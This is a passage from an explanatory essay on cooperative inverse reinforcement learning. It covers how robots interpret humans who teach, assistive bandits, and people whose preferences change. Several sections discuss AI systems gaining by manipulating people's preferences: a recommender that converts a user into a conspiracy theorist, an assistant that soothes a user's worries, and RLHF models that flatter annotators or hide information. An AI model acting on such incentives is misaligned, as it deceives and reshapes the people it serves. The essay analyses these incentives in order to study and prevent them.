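π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) )

Here Q is the total reward the pair can expect from this point on if the robot's current belief is b, and β measures how reliably the human picks the better action. An action that informs the robot has a higher Q if a better-informed robot will be more useful later. As in the 2016 paper, she therefore teaches the robot only as far as doing so helps with the task.

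The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Her choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game, looking for a fixed point at which her choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent. They acknowledge that there may be more than one fixed point, as with the buttons.

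One test of the idea uses a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same behaviour but never works out what she wants.

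With four recipes and no initial bias towards any of them, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

A robot that guessed would be right 25% of the time, so at β = 1 the human's actions are too noisy for either robot to learn much. At β = 5, the pragmatic robot succeeds more than twice as often as the literal one. But in each row, the simulated human behaves as the robot assumes she will, and designers also need to know what happens when she doesn't.

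### Which mismatch does more harm

Suppose that the robot in the grass example later has to cross the same lawn. Crossing earns 3 points if the grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, and going round earns nothing. After seeing the human on the grass, either robot crosses. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot expects ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ from crossing, so it crosses. The pragmatic robot goes round. Averaged over the two possibilities, the four pairings earn:

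| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings have this order in every game with a shared payoff U:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
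3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof holds even if the human doesn't find the best way of teaching, as long as her attempt earns at least as high a payoff with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour would. The payoff can be total reward, as in CIRL, or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

Interpreting a teacher literally therefore never does worse than interpreting a non-teacher as a teacher. A literal robot learns less than it could from a teacher, but a pragmatic robot infers more than it should when someone happens to take the pavement without meaning to teach it anything.

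This doesn't settle which robot to build, because the pragmatic robot also earns the most when people teach. If a share p of people teach, it earns an average of 0.75 + 0.75p in the grass example, while the literal robot earns 1 with everyone. The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average if more than a third of people teach. In another game, the break-even share could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the theorem ranks the payoffs but doesn't give the size of the differences between them.

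### A test with real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people took part, and the researchers excluded two because of missing data. Participants moved through a small grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each participant played with all eight and knew which colours were safe.

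One group only earned points. The other group also knew that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus. This second group behaved differently from the first, taking detours through several safe colours, staying on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and walking back and forth between two safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from their routes than from the first group's.

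Milli and Dragan gave the recordings to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, each of which had to name the reward function it thought most likely. The pragmatic robot assumed that the human received her ordinary reward at every step, plus a bonus of

κ × (the increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

where κ is the weight she gives to teaching. The parameters of both robots' models came from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, who had chosen them so that simulated routes resembled people's.

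As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was less accurate with people who were only earning points than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising, because that pairing should have been the best. The pragmatic robot did better, as expected, when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its problem was that real teachers didn't behave like the model.

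One possibility is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the points-only group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They got similar figures when they let each simulated person switch between literal and pedagogic behaviour from step to step, at a rate estimated for that person.

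This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified and that reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. The test is limited because it used one small task and scored the robots on whether they identified the exact reward function, not on the reward they would have earned. The participants also never saw what either robot inferred from their behaviour, so they could not adjust.

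### Predicting people and inferring their goals

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not make its inferences more accurate when Milli and Dragan tried it. They used the model in which people switch between teaching and not teaching, which predicted the teaching group's moves far better than the purely pedagogic model did.

They show with a small example that a model can even predict behaviour better and infer goals worse. There are two possible goals, θ₁ and θ₂, which the robot considers equally likely, and three possible actions. The data contain three people with goal θ₁, two of whom chose x₁ and one x₂, and six people with goal θ₂, two of whom chose x₂ and four x₃. Two models give these probabilities for each action:

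| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, goal θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, goal θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine actions a joint probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times as high as Model 2's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵. To infer a goal, the robot applies Bayes' rule. Under both models, x₁ can only mean θ₁ and x₃ can only mean θ₂, so only the three people who chose x₂ make a difference. Model 1 treats x₂ as an even bet, and the probability it gives to all three of their true goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives θ₂ two chances in three, which is right for two of the three people, and scores (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print this last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their data contain only two such people.)

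In this example, the inaccurate model does better because its error offsets the robot's mistaken prior. The robot assumes that half of the people have goal θ₂, but two thirds do. With the right prior, Model 1 would also score 0.148.

But prediction and inference can come apart even when the prior is right. For any action x, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | θ) = P(θ | x) · P(x) / P(θ)

so a model can raise its predictive score by improving P(x), its account of how often people take each action overall, while its inference P(θ | x) gets worse. A model of walkers might capture their habit of cutting corners, for instance, which they have whatever their goal, and misjudge what it means when they avoid the grass. Developers could instead choose the model that gives the best inferences, but Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to compute.

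The same distinction affects how much newer evidence can show. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays so that another person could work out which door each key opened. A literal model, in which people put each key wherever is most convenient, had a correlation of 0.32 with their choices. The correlation rose to 0.95 with a pragmatic model that also counts how much each placement reveals. When 50 other people judged which door each key opened, the correlations were much closer, at 0.91 for the literal model and 0.95 for the pragmatic one.

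This is good evidence that people choose informative actions without being told how to, although the roles differ from those in CIRL. The people placing the keys were helping someone whose goal they knew, and the hidden information was about the keys. The correlations measure how well a model predicts people, so they don't show that a robot using the model would infer people's goals correctly.

### A robot that can be corrected

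Fisac returned to the question in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), written with Elle Lazarski. The paper's case for pragmatic robots is based on the earlier block-building game, in which the last two blocks either both go at the side or form an L, with one at the side and one on top.

Let b be the robot's initial belief in the two-sided shape. After the human puts her block at the side, a literal robot's belief rises only to

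2b / (1 + b)

which for b = 0.2 is the earlier figure of 1/3. The belief would have to reach 1/2 before the robot put its own block at the side. More generally, suppose there are two possible goals, with k equally good first moves for the goal she has and m for the other. If her move is one of the best for both goals, the literal robot's belief in the true goal can't go above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). Here k is 1 and m is 2.

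When b is below a third, the literal robot therefore completes the L whatever she does. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the L to put her block on top, so if she puts it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the two-sided shape. It then puts its own block at the side after either move, so her move decides which shape they build. In this small game, a robot that always chose the side without inferring anything would do just as well.

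The paper awards a point for each correct block and deducts one for each wrong block. With b = 0.2, the average scores are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking necessarily holds here too. The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than half of people teach. For other values of b below a third, the break-even share of people who teach is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 14% at b = 0.3 and 89% at b = 0.05. The designer therefore has to be more confident that people will teach when the two-sided shape is rarer.

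The averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. If nobody teaches, the literal robot fails the 20% of people who want the two-sided shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails twice as many, because half of those who want the L put their block at the side, but any of them could have got the L by putting it on top.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* ("corrigible" means open to correction) uses this point to answer Milli and Dragan. It argues that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result even if its model of them is wrong. The block game supports the argument, though if nobody teaches, this control reduces the score by an average of 0.4 points. Whether the control is worth that loss depends on whether people find out what went wrong and get another try.

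The paper also proves that one round of this reasoning, from the literal pair to the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot, can be enough to reach an optimal pair. The theorem has three conditions:

- Separable actions: for each goal, the pedagogic human has best actions that she wouldn't choose for any other goal.
- Teaching at no cost: those actions, followed by the robot's best response, earn as much as the pair could if the robot had known θ.
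- Near-perfect rationality: the result holds in the limit where both players almost always choose the better action, however small its advantage.

Under these conditions, the pair earns as much for every goal as a fully informed pair could, so no other pair can do better. Many games don't meet these conditions. For example, the woman with three possible drinks and two tins doesn't have enough separate actions, and in the office-supplies game, a woman with a θ of 0.49 gives up 0.02 points to teach.

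Near-perfect rationality is a demanding assumption. If a literal robot never makes mistakes, a human who wants the L gets it whichever move she makes, so she has no reason to prefer placing the block on top. The paper gives her a reason by having her imagine a literal robot that occasionally chooses the worse action. This robot makes more mistakes when she places the block at the side, which leaves it only two-thirds sure that she wants the L, than when she places it on top, which makes it certain. If the imagined robot has a rationality parameter of 1, the top is worth 0.44 points more to her than the side. If the parameter is 10, the advantage shrinks to 0.0025 points. For her to choose the top 99 times in 100, her own rationality parameter would have to be about 10 in the first case and about 1,800 in the second.

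Real people may put the block on top just to be clear. In one of Ying and colleagues' puzzles, a key lay on a tray equally far from two doors. People judged that it opened door 2. Under the pragmatic model, they did so because someone placing a key to door 1 would have used a tray further to the left. A pragmatic robot makes the same inference from a block at the side.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their advice suggests. Milli and Dragan compare the robots when the designer may be wrong about people, and data from people support their conclusion. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calculates what a pragmatic robot achieves when people do teach, and tests the result only in simulation. Neither paper tests people who work alongside a robot and can see how it responds.

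On this evidence, a literal robot is the safer choice for strangers whose behaviour is hard to model. A pragmatic robot does better when there are few goals, each has an obvious signal with no downside, and people can learn from a failed attempt. A robot could also allow for both kinds of people. In the block game, if it thinks half of people teach, seeing a block at the side raises its belief in the two-sided shape from 0.2 to exactly 0.5. But Milli and Dragan's failed remedy suggests that allowing for both isn't enough when people depart from the models in other ways, such as by making systematic errors.

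### Training people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot simple and instead making it easier for people to teach. An experiment in the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues lends this some support. New participants watched the recorded routes from the tile game and judged which colours were safe. Some were told that the person who made the route was trying to show them. Watching a route made by someone who was teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while being told that the route was a lesson multiplied them by only 1.14. These learners were people, not robots, but they too gained more from better teaching than from interpreting the routes in a more sophisticated way.

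Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, set out to train human teachers directly. They kept the robot's learning algorithm fixed and first ran simulations to find which demonstrations it learned best from. Every simulated demonstration completed the task, but when the path, grip angle or timing varied between demonstrations, the robot's success rate fell by an average of 70 percentage points.

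The researchers then taught ten novices to give consistent demonstrations. A headset showed them a tube to move through, the correct angle for the gripper and a bar indicating their speed. Ten other novices gave the same number of practice demonstrations without this guidance. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations unaided. Robots that learned from the trained group had success rates that were, on average, 63 percentage points higher in handling blocks and 55 points higher in a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained group's advantage was 24 points in reaching round an obstacle and 39 points in handling fruit they hadn't used before.

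This partly fulfils the hope in the 2016 paper that calculating good strategies could help train people to be better teachers. But the robot in these experiments was learning to perform a task whose goal was already settled, so the results don't show that people can learn to convey θ as effectively. The researchers also chose the lessons to suit one learning algorithm, and a robot with a different algorithm might need different demonstrations.

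## The assumption that people know their preferences and keep them

In a CIRL game, the human observes θ before the first move, and θ stays the same throughout the game. Whether this is true of real people depends on what θ stands for, which Hadfield-Menell has described in three ways.

### Three readings of θ

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dylan Hadfield-Menell says that θ is not quite what people usually mean by preferences. After talking with philosophers, he came to think of it as closer to welfare, which might be more static. He then calls it "an encoding of what you would like the system to do". On AXRP he considers a third reading, in which θ is more like how a person feels from day to day.

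A woman who wants coffee in the morning and tea at night knows what she wants at each moment, and her behaviour shows it, but her wants change during the day. Hadfield-Menell says that if θ stands for wants like these, it is wrong to assume that θ is static. Her long-run welfare, which includes what caffeine does to her sleep, may be stable for years. But she doesn't know all of it when the robot arrives, and he warns that the connection between her welfare and her behaviour might be incredibly complicated.

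Reading θ as an encoding of what the robot should do avoids both problems only if she has already decided how the robot should respond to every change in her, which nobody has done. A rule such as "make whatever I ask for, but no coffee after six" can stay fixed while her wants change, but she would have to make up parts of it as new cases arose, and she might revise them later.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists a similar range of things an assistant could serve: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. IRL infers revealed preferences, the ones people's choices display, and the paper reports an emerging consensus that these are not enough.

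Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a further difficulty in *Constructive Alignment*: people partly construct their preferences as they express them. After a hard choice, people tend to value the option they took more and the other one less, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two contain the same information. CIRL can't represent this, because the robot treats each action as evidence of a θ that already existed. If a robot asks its owner to choose between two unfamiliar drinks, the act of choosing may create the preference that the robot infers from the choice.

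### People who are still finding out

Hadfield-Menell has studied the case where θ is fixed but the human has to discover it. On AXRP he gives the example of an alien, or a child, who has never had tea or coffee. It would be a bad mistake to assume that the first drink they pick is the one they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and two others, models this situation as a game.

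A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after the slot machine. It has N options, called arms, and each pays a reward drawn at random from its own fixed distribution. Here θ describes those distributions, and neither player sees it. Each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards she received.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
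3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot does not see the reward.

Regret is the total reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. It equals Σ (μ* − μₐ), where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μₐ is the average reward of the arm pulled.

If the human already knows what she likes and only slips now and then, helping her is easy. The robot can count her requests and pull the arm she has asked for most often. Suppose her requests are independent of one another and she asks for the better of two drinks 80% of the time. The paper's bound on the expected regret is then

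(μ* − μ) / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 5(μ* − μ)

where μ is the average reward of the worse drink. On average, the robot therefore serves the worse drink at most five times, however long the game lasts. A learner who starts out ignorant can't do as well in general, because her regret has to keep growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail forever if the human is still learning. Suppose a visitor knows that a cup of tea is worth 0.5 to her but has never tried coffee. Seven in ten cups of coffee would be worth 1 to her and the rest 0, so coffee is better by 0.2 on average. She tries coffee first, then asks for whichever drink has the higher average so far. Three times in ten, the first cup is worth 0, so she asks for tea. If the robot settles ties by her latest request, it makes tea from then on, and she never gets a second cup of coffee that could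 change her mind. Averaged over many such visitors, the long-run loss is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per cup.

Suppose a person asks a robot for tea a hundred times because they once had a bad cup of coffee. The robot would be wrong to treat these requests as a hundred independent pieces of evidence that the person prefers tea, since they all depend on that one experience. Random slips cancel out over many requests, but an early mistake by someone still learning what they like can persist, because they stop trying the option that would correct it.

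A robot that knows she is learning can prevent this by sometimes making coffee when she asks for tea. If it does so on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, she drinks only nine unrequested coffees in the first thousand rounds, but they continue indefinitely, so her average for coffee eventually settles near 0.7. She then asks for coffee, and the robot can follow her most frequent request. The paper proves that under a scheme of this kind, the average regret per round goes to zero whenever the human asks most often for the arm that has done best so far.

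### Why a weak learner can be easy to help

People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. A learner who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" chooses the same option again after a good reward and switches after a bad one. Suppose she chooses between coffee, which is good 70% of the time, and tea, which is good half the time. Alone, she switches away from coffee after 30% of cups and from tea after 50%, so in the long run she drinks tea 37.5% of the time. If a good cup is worth 1 and a bad cup 0, she averages 0.075 less per cup than if she always drank coffee, and this loss never shrinks.

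A person who asks for coffee again after a good cup and for tea after a bad one is an ideal partner for a robot. From her requests, the robot can work out all the rewards that it couldn't see, so it can choose drinks as well as any single learner who saw them. The paper proves that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit. By contrast, a careful learner who has had twenty good cups of coffee asks for another whether or not the last one was good, so the robot learns little about that cup from the request.

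The paper expresses this as a bound on information. Let j* be the best arm, let h₁ to hₜ be the human's requests so far, and suppose that the robot's chance of pulling a wrong arm in round t is at most f. Then

I(j*; h₁, …, hₜ) ≥ (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the requests convey about the best arm. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10%, the requests must convey at least 8 bits. This is the inequality behind Cao's bound on feedback, but here the information can build up over many rounds because θ is fixed.

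The human can't pass on more information than she has learned, so the same minimum applies to what she has learned from the rewards. If each reward is either good or bad, she learns at most one bit from each, and she needs at least eight tries before the robot can be that accurate. A robot that always makes its best guess may therefore do badly because it never gives her the experience she needs to guide it.

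The experiments used four arms and 50 rounds, with simple programs playing the human. "Win-stay, lose-shift" had a regret of 3.5 with a trained robot's help and a little over 7 without it. The best unaided strategy, the near-optimal Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. Across a range of human strategies, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five rounds conveyed more information (a correlation of −0.82). Less random strategies were easier to help.

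The robot also needs a suitable model of how the human learns. This table gives the change in total reward, compared with no help, when the robot assumed different things about her:

| Human's actual strategy | Correct model | Knows what she likes, with random slips | Mostly picks the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
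| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Preference learning usually assumes that people already know their preferences. A robot that made this assumption left four of the five learners worse off than no help at all. In a separate test, a robot with the same assumption watched five choices, and for three of the five learners its estimate of the rewards was worse afterwards than before. Other wrong models did less harm. A robot trained to help someone who mostly picks the arm that has done best so far helped all four of the imperfect learners, whereas one trained to help someone who follows the Gittins index harmed every learner except the one using the upper credible limit.

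Even a robot with a correct model of a person's bias may not help them much. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a simulated human an excessive fear of risk and told the robot exactly how strong that fear was. In a game where the risky option was better, the human earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot's help, a difference that was not statistically significant. A learner without the bias earned 100.4.

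None of these experiments involved people. The game also assumes that each reward arrives immediately and that the human can tell how good it was. This assumption fits the taste of coffee better than coffee's effect on sleep, and far better than smoking's effect on the lungs. If θ stands for long-run welfare, the human may have to act for decades before getting evidence about it.

This change doesn't alter CIRL's standard, since the best pair is still the one with the highest expected reward. It does alter the benchmark. When even the human doesn't know θ, no pair can be expected to match a robot that knew it, and a pair can at best do as well as a single learner who sees the rewards. The compact form of Theorem 1 also no longer applies, because the human makes a new private observation every round and the coordinator has to keep track of what she may have experienced as well as what θ may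 be.

### Preferences that change

The evidence that preferences themselves change is harder to interpret. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, judging 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled form. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

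A robot that assumes a fixed θ can treat such reversals as random errors. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which steady noise would not produce. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have thought the matter through and settled on what counts, or they may have grown tired of the task. A designer would want the robot to respect the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices alone don't show which occurred.

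In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what a robot should do when a person's preferences really do change. Two of the co-authors, Russell and Dragan, also co-wrote the CIRL paper. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can also affect what she wants. If its training rewards her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

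They model this with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which θ changes along with the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects her judgement. Each value of θ has its own reward function, which assigns a reward to any step, including steps taken when she had a different θ. The robot knows every θ and how each of its actions will change θ, so no failure in this model is due to the information bottleneck.

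### Putting the change into the state

Hadfield-Menell wondered in the Future of Life Institute interview whether a problem with changing preferences can always be turned into one with static preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that it can, once somebody has chosen a rule U for scoring a whole history. The new problem's state must include the history so far, meaning the states of the world, the robot's actions and the person's successive values of θ. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(history). This is an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, and a policy is optimal in it exactly when it is optimal under U in the original problem.

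The catch is the choice of U. Suppose that every day a recommender system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day with them. If he starts as his ordinary self, the totals over five days are:

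| Who judges each day | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is that day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

Each row is a possible U. The construction turns any of them into a problem with a fixed reward, but it doesn't help a designer choose between them.

A designer might instead add the current θ to the state and write a single reward function R(s, θ, a). The natural way to fill it in is to let each day's Bob judge that day, as in the middle row. This choice is not neutral, because it implies that the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the designer may make it without noticing.

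Carroll and colleagues also argue that the numbers alone may not determine which U is right. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana hates being nudged, while energetic Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat them alike.

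One reply is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the influence works by misleading the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission, but they doubt that designers could ever elicit and write down all the relevant factors.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
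|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The robot gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | It can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the robot | The robot can't help her improve on that course |
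| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the robot doesn't alter how she develops | It may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the robot is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen θ | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could come to have | It may allow only inaction |

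Some existing systems loosely resemble entries in this table. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A model can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information.

A robot that optimises initial reward can still influence people's preferences, even though it ignores later preferences and so seems to have no reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the robot learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. The robot can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The robot encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the robot keeps encouraging him because he would have approved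 before he became one.

Another idea is to limit how far ahead the system plans. Under real-time reward, converting Bob earns 0 over two days and leaving him alone earns 20, so a system that plans only two days ahead leaves him alone. Over three days, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. But clickbait raises a user's reward immediately and loses her trust later, so a system chooses it when planning one step ahead but not when planning further. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the planning horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

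ParetoUD, the authors' own proposal, allows a policy π only if every reachable θ rates it at least as highly as the robot doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the robot picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any other passing policy that is better for some θ is worse for another. This permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. The test also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a news feed because it always has to show something.

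### A friend who becomes addicted

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Lucas Perry asks what happens if he gets hooked on drugs over the next three years while a robot keeps learning from his behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replies that Perry takes a philosophical stance in saying that his values have changed, since his beliefs could have changed instead.

The robot should respond differently to a change in someone's values than to a change in his beliefs. Suppose a friend now takes a drug every day. If his values have changed, θ now gives the drug a high reward, and the right response depends on whether his earlier or current values should count. If only his beliefs have changed, θ is unchanged. He may wrongly think the drug is harmless, and then the robot should tell him so. Or he may have discovered a pleasure he didn't know about, and then there may be nothing to correct. He may also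 have the same values and beliefs as before but be unable to act on them. His daily behaviour could look much the same in all these cases.

The robot from the assistive bandit would handle this badly, because that game assumes that θ is fixed and that the human's reward always accurately reflects what is good for her. When the friend comes back for the drug every day, the robot concludes that he has found his best arm and helps him get more. If it was exploring on his behalf, it may have given him the first dose. Hadfield-Menell mentions wire-heading, in which a learner finds a way to stimulate its own reward signal, and says it is incredibly hard to distinguish from someone having found something he really likes.

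Perry thinks the friend's case is obvious because he is losing control, sacrificing all his other values and shortening his life. Hadfield-Menell agrees with every point, but says these are normative assumptions a friend makes in judging the case. Both are partly right. A robot could look for the signs Perry lists, such as failed attempts to stop. But someone with a newborn baby also gives up much of what she used to value and can't simply stop, and few people would want a robot to intervene. To treat the two differently, the robot needs some view about which changes in a life are good.

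Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but point out that existing reward-learning methods mix beliefs, moods and preferences together. A designer who models beliefs separately still has to decide how to use them. For example, she could have the robot score each step as the person would if his beliefs were correct, so that the robot gains nothing by deceiving him.

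In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat this as a partial solution. The robot serves the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Their example is the assistive bandit, a model in which she is still learning what those preferences are. They would extend the idea to what she would want after more reflection. But preferences can also drift, or change because a person deliberately takes up a new way of life or adapts to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information won't show which of them the robot should serve.

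### Weighing earlier and later selves

One response is to give every self some weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) on the difficult question of how much weight past, present and future selves should have. Bob's case shows how much depends on the answer. If ordinary Bob's judgement has weight w and the conspiracy theorist's has weight 1 − w, leaving him alone is better on any given day if

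10w − 100(1 − w) > −100w + 100(1 − w)

which holds when w is above 20/31, or about 65%. With equal weights, the system should convert him. If the conspiracy theorist felt half as strongly, with scores of −50 and 50, ordinary Bob would need only 48% of the weight. The designer therefore has to compare the strength of feeling of two selves who never exist at the same time, as well as choosing the weights.

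Weighting each of a person's successive selves by how long it lasts would let the robot influence the weights. It could create the self whose approval is easiest to earn, then make that self last long enough to get most of the weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that adding up time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

Kanwal and Tran reply to the 2024 paper on changing rewards. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real settings, and they consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable. Their robot maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. Their model tracks beliefs separately from preferences, which it divides into layers such as short-term wants, goals, identity and values. One limit caps the conflict between these layers, and another caps how much the person would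 regret the whole history when she looks back from the end.

These limits allow a robot to be useful, which ParetoUD often doesn't, but they bring back earlier problems. The limit on regret relies on the final self's judgment, so it doesn't protect Bob the conspiracy theorist, who regrets nothing. A robot could also reduce conflict between someone's layers by talking her out of her long-term values. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want bounds on manipulation and on distorted beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come mainly from these. Someone must also decide how large each limit is. The proposal is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on a working system.

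Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim to meet an ideal of a good assistant that society defines collectively, rather than to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person values, and it leaves hard choices to her while helping her make informed ones. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating them, and it respects other people. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

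For Bob, the ideal gives the answer most people expect, since a good assistant wouldn't turn him into a conspiracy theorist to please him. Alice's case is harder because a good assistant respects both her considered values, which favour her first instruction, and her autonomy, which favours the second. Human assistants deal with such conflicts every day without a theory. Carroll and colleagues take some hope from this, because it suggests that designers could build acceptable assistants without first finding an optimal rule.

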